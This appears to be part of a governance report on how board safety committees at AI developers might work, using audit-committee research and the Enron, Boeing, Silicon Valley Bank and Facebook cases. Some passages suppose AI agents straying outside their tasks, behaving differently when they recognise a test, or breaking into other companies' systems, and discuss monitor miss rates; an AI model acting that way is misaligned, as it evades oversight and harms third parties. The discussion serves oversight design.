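Until such data exist, a board can take only rough guidance from the older studies. They give little reason to expect much from replacing the last insider on a committee that already has an independent majority, and more reason to look for people with directly relevant skills. The closest equivalent of an accountant on an audit committee is probably a professional tester of AI safeguards. A former technology executive is more like the general financial experts whose appointments investors did not react to. Outside directors did worst where learning about the company was difficult, and few companies are harder for outsiders to understand than a frontier AI developer. Internal audit and paid advisers are therefore more valuable to a safety committee than to most boards.

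The bank studies also suggest giving the person in charge of safety high rank and direct access to the board. Their warning about expertise may also apply to AI companies, since an AI specialist who owns shares in the company may understand a dangerous model well and still vote to release it.

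## Interviews, surveys and experiments with committee members and auditors

A company's annual filing lists the members of its audit committee and how often they met, but not what anyone asked in the meetings. Most of a committee's work is confidential, and Tapestry Networks' *Audit Committee Realities* (2020) notes that many stakeholders are poorly informed about what committees do.

Researchers have interviewed audit committee members and auditors about how committees work. Interviews can reveal, for example, that management and the auditor settled a dispute before the directors heard of it, which can't be inferred from the number of meetings. But few directors will admit to an interviewer that they only skim the committee's papers. In experiments, researchers instead give internal auditors an invented case and record their decisions. The researchers choose who reports to whom, which avoids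 the problem that well-run companies may choose better reporting lines. However, the auditors' careers don't depend on these decisions, so they may decide differently in a real case.

### Substance and ceremony

For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at US public companies about six areas of their work. They compared the answers with two theories. Agency theory predicts that directors will actually monitor executives. According to institutional theory, companies set up committees largely because investors and regulators expect them to, and a committee may follow the expected procedures without changing anything.

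Neither theory fully explained the answers. Many members worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining ceremonial committees. Yet the researchers found both real monitoring and ceremony in all six areas. The answers also varied with members' accounting expertise and with whether they joined before or after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

This suggests that the same committee can do real work on some matters and be ceremonial on others. Directors might question the finance chief for an hour about a doubtful sale, then reappoint the external auditor in two minutes because the finance chief likes the firm. A safety committee might likewise examine a filter in detail but never ask who decided which models the auditors could test.

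External auditors, who attend the meetings of many audit committees, saw a large improvement after Sarbanes-Oxley. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest audit firms, repeating a study they had done around 2000. In the earlier study, auditors often described committees as passive and ritualistic. By 2006, according to a report in *CFO*, auditors found committees much more active and knowledgeable, and met with them more than six times a year on average, up from two or three.

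The 22 US directors interviewed for Cohen, Hayes and colleagues' *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* generally thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) had improved monitoring, and credited its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. But researchers writing for Canada's Smith School of Business argue that regulation changed the culture of audit firms more than that of audit committees, because directors still tend to see their main job as supporting management.

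Committee members' opinions of their committee are weak evidence of how well it works. Gendron and Bédard (2006), in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness*, studied how people who attended audit committee meetings at three Canadian companies came to believe that their committees were effective. The ceremony of the meetings contributed to that belief. A private session with the auditor, for instance, can reassure directors even if the auditor says nothing important.

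The fear of looking foolish can also keep people quiet. Compernolle, in *Fonctionnement et efficacité du comité d'audit*, drew on 59 interviews with people who attended the audit committees of 32 of France's largest listed companies. She found that managing the impression they made on others was central to these meetings, and that the risk of losing face weighed differently on people of different status. A retired bank executive on a safety committee may well hesitate to ask what a "jailbreak" is in front of the engineers who prevent them. (It is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards.)

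### Decisions made before the meeting

US law makes the audit committee responsible for hiring the external auditor, but the auditors told Cohen and colleagues that management was still "the driving force". Some thought chief executives had become more involved since the law passed. Wright told CFO that directors tend to follow management's advice because management works with the auditors every day.

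Committees were also less useful in disputes than lawmakers intended. About half of the auditors said that talking to the committee did not help them resolve disagreements with management. The two sides often settled first and then presented the settlement to the committee. Wright thought this made some sense, since a committee can't deal with every problem, but worried that important disagreements might never reach it.

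These interviews are two decades old, and "about half" means roughly 15 people. Still, the pressures would be much the same at an AI company. The safety team will deal with the outside evaluator every day, while the directors will see them a few times a year, so even a committee with the sole legal right to choose the evaluator could easily end up approving the safety team's favourite. To avoid this, the directors could interview several candidates themselves. They could also ask the evaluator for a list of every significant disagreement with management, including settled ones, much as US banks' auditors must report the accounting treatments they discussed with management.

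Contact outside the meeting can help oversight. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, describes a case study by Turley and Zaman of one British company, whose audit committee appeared most effective through informal processes. An auditor may tell the committee's chair something over the phone that they would not say in front of executives. A director quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024) had counted 28 managers at his last audit committee meeting.

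### Do auditors speak more freely to a committee?

The usual advice is that internal auditors should report to the board or its audit committee, and Schuett follows it in his proposal for AI developers. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, argues that reporting this way helps auditors to be objective.

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The experiment varied how high the risk was and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. The researchers also asked about personal threats, meaning harm that the auditors might suffer because of their report.

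Auditors felt more threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee than when they had to report it to management. The threat led them to lower their ratings, so the committee would have received a milder assessment than management. The usual advice implies the opposite, that auditors who report to the committee feel safer and give franker ratings.

One plausible explanation is that taking a problem to management gives the responsible executive a chance to fix it quietly. Reporting it to the committee exposes the executive in front of the board, and the auditor still has to work with that executive afterward.

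Norman and colleagues also tested a possible remedy called decomposition, in which an auditor judges separate parts of the fraud risk, such as the motive and the opportunity, before giving an overall rating. Decomposition did not have the expected benefits, so a more detailed form may not be enough to make auditors candid.

The experiment compared what internal auditors tell management with what they tell the audit committee. It does not show that auditors should report to management, because the committee needs to know how much of the truth reaches the directors. Suppose auditors find 100 serious defects. If they report to management, they call 90 of them serious, but management passes on only 60% of those without softening them, so the committee learns of 54. If they report directly to the committee, fear leads them to call only 70 serious, but the committee learns of all of them. With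 these invented numbers, direct reporting is better for the committee even though the auditors are less candid.

Another experiment gives mixed support for having internal auditors report directly to the audit committee. In Hoos, Messier and colleagues' *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (2018), 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry assessed a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. Some worked in audit teams used as a "management training ground", where people spend a short time before promotion to management. In those teams, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. In the other teams, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. However, the auditors' overall recommendations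 were more favourable to the investment when they reported to the committee, which the researchers had not expected.

*The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) reports an experiment with auditors in the United States and India. The results did not support the prediction that career auditors who reported to the committee's chair would be more cautious than those who reported to the chief financial officer. In another experiment, auditors were somewhat less likely to call a specific control defect a material weakness when management had the main influence over their team, which is consistent with the usual advice.

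Rodgers and Al Fayi (2019), in *Ethical pathways of internal audit reporting lines*, call the earlier findings on reporting lines inconsistent. They also note that Norman and colleagues tested only highly experienced auditors, and that less experienced ones might have behaved differently. This matters for AI companies, whose audit teams will be new.

The evidence shows that giving auditors a direct line to the committee does not automatically make their reports candid. The direct line is still worth keeping because it prevents executives from editing the reports. But the committee also has to protect auditors from retaliation, and its members should recognize that a mildly worded report may describe a serious problem.

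### Auditors who expect a promotion

Internal auditors' career prospects may matter as much as their reporting line. Eller gave internal auditors a case in which an auditor had discovered accounting fraud. The auditor was being groomed for a management job in some versions but not others, and the fraud was worth either 1% or 30% of the company's net income.

The prospect of a management job made auditors less likely to report the fraud to their superior, even though they strongly agreed in every version that auditors have a personal duty to report fraud. They considered the large fraud more serious than the small one but were no more likely to report it. In the training-ground version, they felt no more urgency about a fraud worth 30% of income than about one worth 1%.

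Giving the audit committee control over auditors' promotions might not make them more objective. Hoos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman in which auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective, and giving the committee more power also reduced objectivity. An auditor who wants a promotion may try to please whoever controls it.

AI companies are likely to run into this problem, because a natural way to staff an audit team is to borrow a safety engineer for 18 months and then return them to a research group. During that time, the engineer might have to audit the executive who runs the group they hope to join. Auditors who own shares in the company face a similar conflict if a critical report could delay the release that makes those shares valuable.

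A company can reduce these conflicts by hiring career auditors, paying them in cash and barring them for some years from jobs in the teams they audit. Job security may help too. Eller cites an experiment with 185 internal auditors in which Xu and Ziegenfuss found that rewards such as cash or a long-term employment contract made reporting more likely. But paying auditors cash for each finding might encourage them to report trivial defects.

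The committee also has to decide how soon it wants to hear about a problem. Kaplan and Schultz surveyed 119 heads of internal audit about what they would do after uncovering or suspecting fraud. According to Eller's summary, 59% said they would investigate further, 15% would go to the chief executive or chief financial officer, and only 11% would go to the audit committee immediately. Investigating before accusing anyone is sensible, and a few weeks' delay may not matter much for a fraud that has run for years. But an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' systems can do a lot of damage in a day, so the committee could require the auditors to report findings like that to its chair within hours.

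### How much time directors have

Audit committees were already busy before they were asked about AI. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ)'s *Audit Committee*, published in 2022 and based on interviews with committee chairs and members, describes many committees as overseeing a range of new risks with an ever-increasing workload. The CAQ calls itself "the voice of the public company audit profession" in the Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Role of the Internal Auditor*. Audit firms sell services to the companies that these committees oversee, so they have an interest in committees appearing both diligent and in need of help. The interviewees also had little reason to understate their workload. The claim that their duties have grown is still believable, because readers can easily check it against what boards and regulators assign to committees.

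Some of the directors in Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* said their audit committee meetings last no more than 90 minutes. A committee that met for 90 minutes six times a year would have nine hours in total. If the company released six major models that year, the directors would have an hour and a half for each, including its tests, its safeguards and the repair of old defects. They would also read papers at home, but they could question the people who wrote them only during those nine hours.

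In the survey behind *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), audit committee members reported spending the most time on the company's general control environment and on monitoring whether controls keep working. They reported spending the least on specific controls over revenue and on information and communication. It makes sense to leave specific controls to the auditors, but giving less time to information and communication is riskier, because a committee that doesn't ask how problems get reported within the company may not notice when those reports stop reaching it.

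A separate safety committee would have more time for AI than an audit committee with AI added to its agenda. Tapestry Networks found that audit committee meetings tend to be shorter at companies with separate committees for subjects such as cybersecurity and risk. Some committees also hold "deep dives" outside the regular schedule, which would suit the review of a complicated model evaluation. But a small board may have to put the same few directors on both committees, which would give them more meetings to attend.

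### Can part-time directors judge a technical safety report?

AI specialists supported board oversight well before the accord. In 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and six colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 proposals, including a board risk committee and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Of these respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should have outsiders audit their models. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the survey does not represent the whole field. Respondents also said only that companies should adopt these measures, not whether directors could understand the reports they received.

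Suppose an outside evaluator stages 60 attempts by an AI agent to stray outside its task, and the company's monitor catches all of them. A director still can't confidently rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%, because a monitor that misses one attempt in 20 would catch all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). If agents made 1,000 such attempts in a year, almost 50 could go unnoticed at that rate.

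A director who knows some statistics could work this out. It is harder to judge whether the 60 attempts resembled what a capable agent would do, or whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Any director can ask these questions, but if the evaluator replies that the team used the best available methods, a director without technical knowledge can't tell whether those methods were good enough.

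An audit committee can leave most such judgments to its auditor. Until AI evaluators have standards and inspections comparable to those for auditors, safety committee members will have to make more of these judgments themselves.

Some of the directors' work needs little technical knowledge. Before a test, they can insist that the company write down what result would delay a release, and afterwards they can check whether the company followed that rule. They can ask whether the evaluator tested the version that customers will use. They can also track which defects are overdue for repair. But a committee of laypeople could do all of this well and still approve a dangerous model because the test was too easy.

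One answer is to appoint experts. The statistical studies suggest that directly relevant skills help more than general business experience, and OpenAI chose a machine-learning professor, Zico Kolter, to chair its committee in 2024. But nobody is an expert in everything such a committee covers. Someone who understands how models learn may know little about pathogens or network attacks. The other directors may also defer to a lone expert, leaving the committee's judgment to one part-time member. Appointing experts also doesn't solve the problem of members' limited time.

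The committee could instead have its own staff. Two or three full-time specialists could read the raw test results, sit in on technical meetings and tell the directors which few pages of a 300-page report to challenge. The findings from the experiments on promotion apply to these specialists too, so the committee should hire them on long contracts and keep them from moving straight into management. They would still depend on the company's engineers for access, and after a few years they might come to see problems as the engineers do.

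Outside advisers are less likely to adopt the company's outlook, and they can bring rare skills for a few weeks at a time. A committee might ask a biosecurity laboratory for a second opinion on an alarming test result. However, directors usually have to suspect a problem before they call an adviser, and a firm that hopes to win evaluation work from the company has a reason to soften its criticism.

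Staff would probably help most, because even a committee of experts would not have time to read everything. Advisers are better suited to disputed results. The committee also needs at least two directors with technical expertise, so that when one says a test was good enough, another can disagree.

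## Cases from outside AI: Enron, Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and Facebook

When a company fails badly enough, courts and official investigators can demand the minutes and briefing papers that researchers seldom get to read. Such records exist for the energy trader Enron, the aircraft maker Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and Facebook. Some of the warnings in them never reached the directors, and others did but had no effect.

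### Enron's auditors warned its audit committee

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) draws on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents. Enron's audit committee had excellent credentials. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. Only one of the six members appeared to have limited familiarity with complex accounting.

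Enron's audit committee heard about the accounting risks early. In February 1999, at a meeting of about 90 minutes in London, auditors from Arthur Andersen gave the members one page that rated Enron's main accounting issues as high risk. The lead auditor, David Duncan, had written on his own copy that many of the practices "push limits". Another Andersen partner later confirmed through his lawyer that the auditors had told the committee this. But Duncan's note also said that Andersen was "on board" with all the practices, and the auditors recommended no changes. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

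Jaedicke remembered the briefings differently. He testified that he had known the transactions were risky but did not recall hearing "push limits". He said that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, even with no executives in the room, the usual answer was "one of comfort". Both accounts may be largely true, because an auditor who calls a practice high risk and then approves it gives directors a reason to relax.

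Andersen was more worried in private. On 5 February 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and whether some of Enron's earnings amounted to "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron. About a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the company's disclosures and would sign off on them. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so the committee had little chance of hearing about these doubts from anyone else.

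Fastow had a conflict of interest because he managed and partly owned investment partnerships, known as LJM, that did business with Enron. They bought assets from Enron and made other deals that improved its published accounts, which put him on both sides of the negotiations. Enron's code of conduct prohibited this, but the board approved three waivers. It granted the first in June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a power plant and a new corporate jet.

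The directors said they were comfortable with the conflict because Enron had controls, including a yearly review of the LJM deals by the audit committee. For the first review, the members received one sheet listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it with the chief accounting officer. The second review covered 12 deals in about the same time. No committee member ever asked to see the approval forms that Enron was supposed to complete for each deal. The forms were usually only a few pages long and included a checklist meant to ensure a fair price.

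The approval forms for Enron's deals would have raised questions. *Report of the Special Investigation* (Powers, 2002), the result of an inquiry commissioned by Enron's board, was presented two months after the bankruptcy. It found that some deals had no approval forms and others lacked the required signatures. In at least 13 cases, the people negotiating for Enron and the people negotiating for LJM all reported to Fastow.

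The directors also relied on controls that mostly weren't carried out. They believed that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was approving every LJM deal, but Skilling testified that he hadn't known he was supposed to. In October 2000, the finance committee asked Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, to find out how much Fastow was earning from LJM. LeMaistre twice asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers. He didn't name Fastow because he didn't want to start gossip, and he dropped the matter when he received no figures. A year later, after a newspaper had reported on the deals, he and another director called Fastow and learned that he had received $45 million, which LeMaistre called "incredible" in his notes.

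All 13 directors rejected the blame and said that management and Andersen had hidden the problems. The subcommittee accepted that the directors had sometimes been misled, but found that they had known about and authorised much of what went wrong. Accountability failed partly because Andersen softened its doubts when reporting them. The more serious failure was that the audit committee knew that the accounting was risky and that the finance chief had a conflict of interest, but investigated neither.

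The subcommittee recommended that audit committee chairs have accounting or financial expertise, but Enron's chair already had it, which makes the advice to appoint experts less reassuring. The subcommittee's proposal to stop the outside auditor from also selling internal audit and consulting services fits the case better. An even easier precaution for a safety committee would be to pick one model release each year and read the original test records and approvals instead of management's summary.

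### The duty to set up a reporting system and heed it

Enron's directors had a reporting system and ignored it. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, whether the directors ignored a reporting system or never set one up. The rule comes from a 1996 court decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it.

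A director can be liable under the *Caremark* rule in either of two situations:

- The board made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would inform it of the company's central risks.
- The board had such a system but knowingly ignored the warnings it produced.

Shareholders have to show bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* notes that courts have called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law on which to win a judgment.

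For more than two decades, judges dismissed most of these claims early. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers saw tests that found listeria, but the results did not reach the board. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* describes how judges later applied this reasoning to a drug company's compliance with regulations and a car parts company's financial reporting.

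### Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe the software before the first crash. Shareholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021).

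At that stage, a judge must assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. But the allegations were unusually well documented, because Delaware law had let the shareholders obtain internal Boeing records before they sued. When the records didn't show the board discussing aircraft safety at a given meeting, the judge could infer that it hadn't.

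On this account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but did not specifically address aircraft safety. The full board set aside no regular time for the subject, and no rule required managers to bring safety problems to the directors. Before the first crash, Boeing's engineers and managers knew of concerns about the 737 MAX that never reached the board. In the terms of the earlier worked example, people inside Boeing had detected defects but had no channel for reporting them.

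After the first crash, the directors knew that something was wrong. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes the second half of the ruling, on red flags that the board allegedly ignored in the five months between the crashes. The directors allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem, and attendance at their first call about it was optional. A safety committee with its own experts might have asked whether the aircraft should keep flying, but it might also have accepted management's assurances.

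The directors settled for $237.5 million soon after the ruling, without admitting fault, so the allegations never went to trial. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases where independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. Directors of AI companies may face similar claims. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved to Texas in 2024. A shareholder would have a good argument that the safety of frontier models is mission critical to a company that sells little else. The argument would be weaker at Nvidia or Google, and weaker still where no law set a safety standard. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulation, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable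 for misjudging ordinary business risks.

The rule can also encourage empty procedure, because creating a safety committee and scheduling meetings largely protects directors against the first kind of claim, even if the meetings achieve little. The second kind depends on warnings the directors received, so a nervous board has some reason to want alarming results left out of its papers. A committee can counter this by requiring written findings and recording what it did about each one. The record would help directors who had acted to defend themselves, and would be evidence against any who hadn't.

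### The new committee and the door plug

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. On 5 January 2024, minutes after a 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew out, but everyone survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and that four bolts were missing when they closed it. Nobody had recorded the opening, so, as with the unmonitored browsing tool at the imaginary AI company, nothing in the records prompted a check. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. They also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for failing to deal with Boeing's repeated problems in recording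 the removal of parts.

The accident shows that a dedicated committee, in place for more than four years, did not ensure that Boeing fixed a known weakness in its factory. The committee may still have prompted other repairs that prevented accidents, and nobody can know how Boeing would have done without it. But the defect was an ordinary one, and a committee that asked which findings kept recurring would have had a fair chance of hearing about it, unless those findings never reached the directors.

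The committee still depended on employees being willing to report problems, and there are signs that some information didn't get past the lower levels of the company. In February 2024, an expert panel that had been studying Boeing's safety culture for the FAA since before the accident reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees. It also found that some employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

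### Silicon Valley Bank had the committee, the findings and the examiners

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 even though it had much of what Boeing's board lacked, including a risk committee and government examiners.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups, and its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 to more than $200 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose steeply in 2022. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, and the next day its customers withdrew about $42 billion.

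The Federal Reserve (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It blamed the bank's executives for failing to manage basic risks, the directors for failing to hold the executives accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The Fed had an interest in blaming the bank, so its criticism of its own staff is more persuasive.

Silicon Valley Bank's management did not properly highlight the bank's vulnerability to withdrawals in its updates to the directors until November 2022. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while interest rates were rising.

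The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's annual filing for shareholders. Anyone who judged the committee by how often it met would have thought it was improving.

The bank's handling of its own risk limits was worse. SVB had set a limit on how much a change in interest rates could reduce its value, and had exceeded it on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank changed its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. Deposits that stay for years can safely fund bonds that last for years, so the new assumption reduced the calculated risk even though the bonds and the customers were the same.

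An AI company could similarly change how it scores a test of dangerous capabilities just after a model fails it. The change might be an improvement, as a revised deposit model might have been. A safety committee can't always tell whether the new scoring is better, but it can require management to report every change to a test or threshold along with the result under the old method.

Examiners had noticed many other problems, and when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In May 2022, supervisors had criticised the effectiveness of the board, the risk management programme and internal audit. They began preparing an enforcement agreement later that year but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. According to the review, the board often treated the findings as a compliance exercise. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term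 earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, so ignoring a finding had little effect on their pay.

Supervisors had access to SVB's records, a protection the accord lacks, but this was not enough because they were slow to use what they knew. They may also have focused on the wrong things. When the bank failed, they still rated its management of interest rate risk as satisfactory and were only planning to downgrade it. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

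Supervisors correctly criticized SVB's board and risk management in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed. An examiner might have struggled to justify those criticisms under a standard that generally requires likely financial harm, because the bank was still profitable. Supporters of the narrower bank rules adopted in 2026 can still cite SVB as an example of examiners making many criticisms of process while missing the risk that caused the failure. But the record supports ranking findings by the damage they could lead to more than it supports having fewer of them. A safety committee that receives a list of 31 open defects needs to know which of them could cause a catastrophe.

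### Facebook's privacy committee

The Facebook case most resembles the accord. In 2019, a US regulator made Facebook, now called Meta, set up an independent board committee to receive reports from an outside assessor. Meta is one of the accord's six signatories.

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy practices. In 2017, the outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. Its report covered two years, including the period when Facebook learned that data on millions of its users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

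The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter arrangement, designed to last 20 years. A court approved it in April 2020. Several of its terms deal with ways in which the steps from detection to repair can fail:

- The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence behind its conclusions and explain why that evidence is sufficient. It may not rely primarily on what management asserts.
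- The privacy committee, made up of independent directors with relevant knowledge, meets the assessor every quarter, including a session without executives. After each full assessment, it asks about any difficulties the assessor had with management.
- Management then has to show the committee its plans for repairing the problems the assessor raised.
- Facebook chooses the assessor, but the FTC can reject the choice, and the company cannot appoint or remove an assessor without the approval of a majority of the committee.
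- The FTC receives every assessment within ten days of its completion and can demand the assessor's documents.
- Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify compliance to the FTC every quarter and every year.

The order also requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of a new or changed product before launching it. If the risks are significant, Facebook must record which safeguards it considered but did not use, and why. An assessor can then see which protections the company rejected, which a test of the finished product wouldn't reveal. The detailed reviews go to the assessor before each quarterly committee meeting. The committee hears about material risks but has no power of its own to block a launch.

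### Protection from the controlling shareholder

The order required Facebook to change its corporate charter so that Zuckerberg alone could not vote out a member of the privacy committee for good-faith work on it. Such a removal requires two-thirds of shareholder votes, which the FTC (2019) explained was more than Zuckerberg controlled. The same threshold applies if shareholders give another reason in order to evade the rule.

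The two-thirds rule gives directors limited protection. If Zuckerberg held 60% of the votes, he would need only about one in six of the other votes to remove a director. The rule also covers only removal, so it doesn't protect a director whose term is ending. Another committee of independent directors, rather than management, decides whom to nominate, but Zuckerberg also has most of the votes when that committee's members are elected to the board.

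The accord has nothing comparable. It differs from the order on almost every point that would make a committee harder to ignore:

| | Facebook order | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with possible penalties | Voluntary |
| Approval of the outside reviewer | A majority of the committee and the FTC | Not specified |
| Reviewer's evidence | Must list it; may not rely mainly on management | No rule |
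| Meetings without executives | Every quarter | Not required |
| Outside access to reports | The FTC receives every assessment | None |
| Certification by executives | Quarterly and yearly | None |
| Protection of committee members | Two-thirds vote to remove them for committee work | None |

The order also lists what the company's privacy programme must contain, which gives the assessor a standard to measure it against. Such a list would be harder to write for AI safety, but the order's other terms are not specific to privacy. A board could adopt most of them for a safety committee by amending the committee's charter and the contract with the auditor.

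### What the assessor found and what followed

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, according to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023), a commentary critical of the FTC. Protiviti delivered its report in 2021 and, by the FTC's later account, identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This looks like an improvement on PwC's reassuring 2017 report. The stricter rules on evidence may have helped Protiviti find the gaps, although a new programme is also likely to have more of them.

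In May 2023, the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply with the order and proposed tougher terms. The FTC relied heavily on the assessor's work and alleged that the number and seriousness of the deficiencies created substantial risks to the public. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could communicate with in its Messenger Kids app. The public cannot judge the main accusation. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that the FTC redacted so much of the public document that readers can't tell which deficiencies the assessor found.

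One proposal would have gone well beyond the agreement by barring Meta from releasing a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The assessor, rather than the committee, could in effect have held up a launch. Another proposal would have banned Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

The American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report, the first of a series due every two years, when a newer one was probably about to appear. The criticism is fair, because a first assessment is supposed to find gaps, and whether the company had closed them by the second would be better evidence of the committee's effectiveness. If the order was working, the directors had seen the findings, met the assessor without executives and received management's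 plans to fix the gaps. The public record does not show how hard they pressed management or how many of the gaps it had closed by 2023.

Meta (2024) contested the allegations in a 179-page response and went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. In March 2024, a federal judge refused to halt the proceeding. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC’s Change to Privacy Pact* (2024), he wrote that continuing would be in the public interest if the FTC was right that Meta was putting privacy at risk. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) concluded in January 2025 that the commission had the authority to change such orders.

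An appeals court overturned a ruling that had dismissed one of Meta's challenges and sent the case back. In April 2026, nearly three years after the FTC made its allegations, the government was still asking a judge to let the FTC reopen the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Facebook's shareholders brought a *Caremark* claim over the company's earlier privacy failures. The defendants, including Zuckerberg, settled on the second day of the trial in July 2025, so no judge ruled on what the directors should have done.

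The Facebook committee is therefore better evidence about design than about results. An outside assessor with strong rights found weaknesses, but the repairs are hard to trace, even though a regulator receives every assessment. And if litigation over a binding order can last years, a company will find it even easier to delay the consequences of a voluntary promise.

### What failures can't show

Investigators examined these boards because something had gone wrong, so the boards' faults may explain less than they seem to. Suppose auditors give 1,000 audit committees a warning like the one Enron's received, and 600 of them ask no further questions. If 1% of the companies later collapse regardless of what their committees did, investigators will examine ten failures and find that about six of the committees asked no further questions. They will probably conclude that this contributed to the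 collapses, though in this example it made no difference. To find out whether it matters, they would also have to read the committee minutes of the other 990 companies.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. The Senate investigators drew up a chart of more than a dozen incidents over three years that should have worried Enron's directors. At the time, those incidents were scattered through thick briefing papers, among many matters that turned out to be harmless.

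Cases of failure are better for showing that a safeguard can fail than for estimating how often board committees succeed, which requires a comparison group. Enron shows that expert members, regular briefings and private sessions with the auditor don't ensure that a committee will act. SVB's risk committee met 18 times in a year without getting the risk under control, even with examiners watching.

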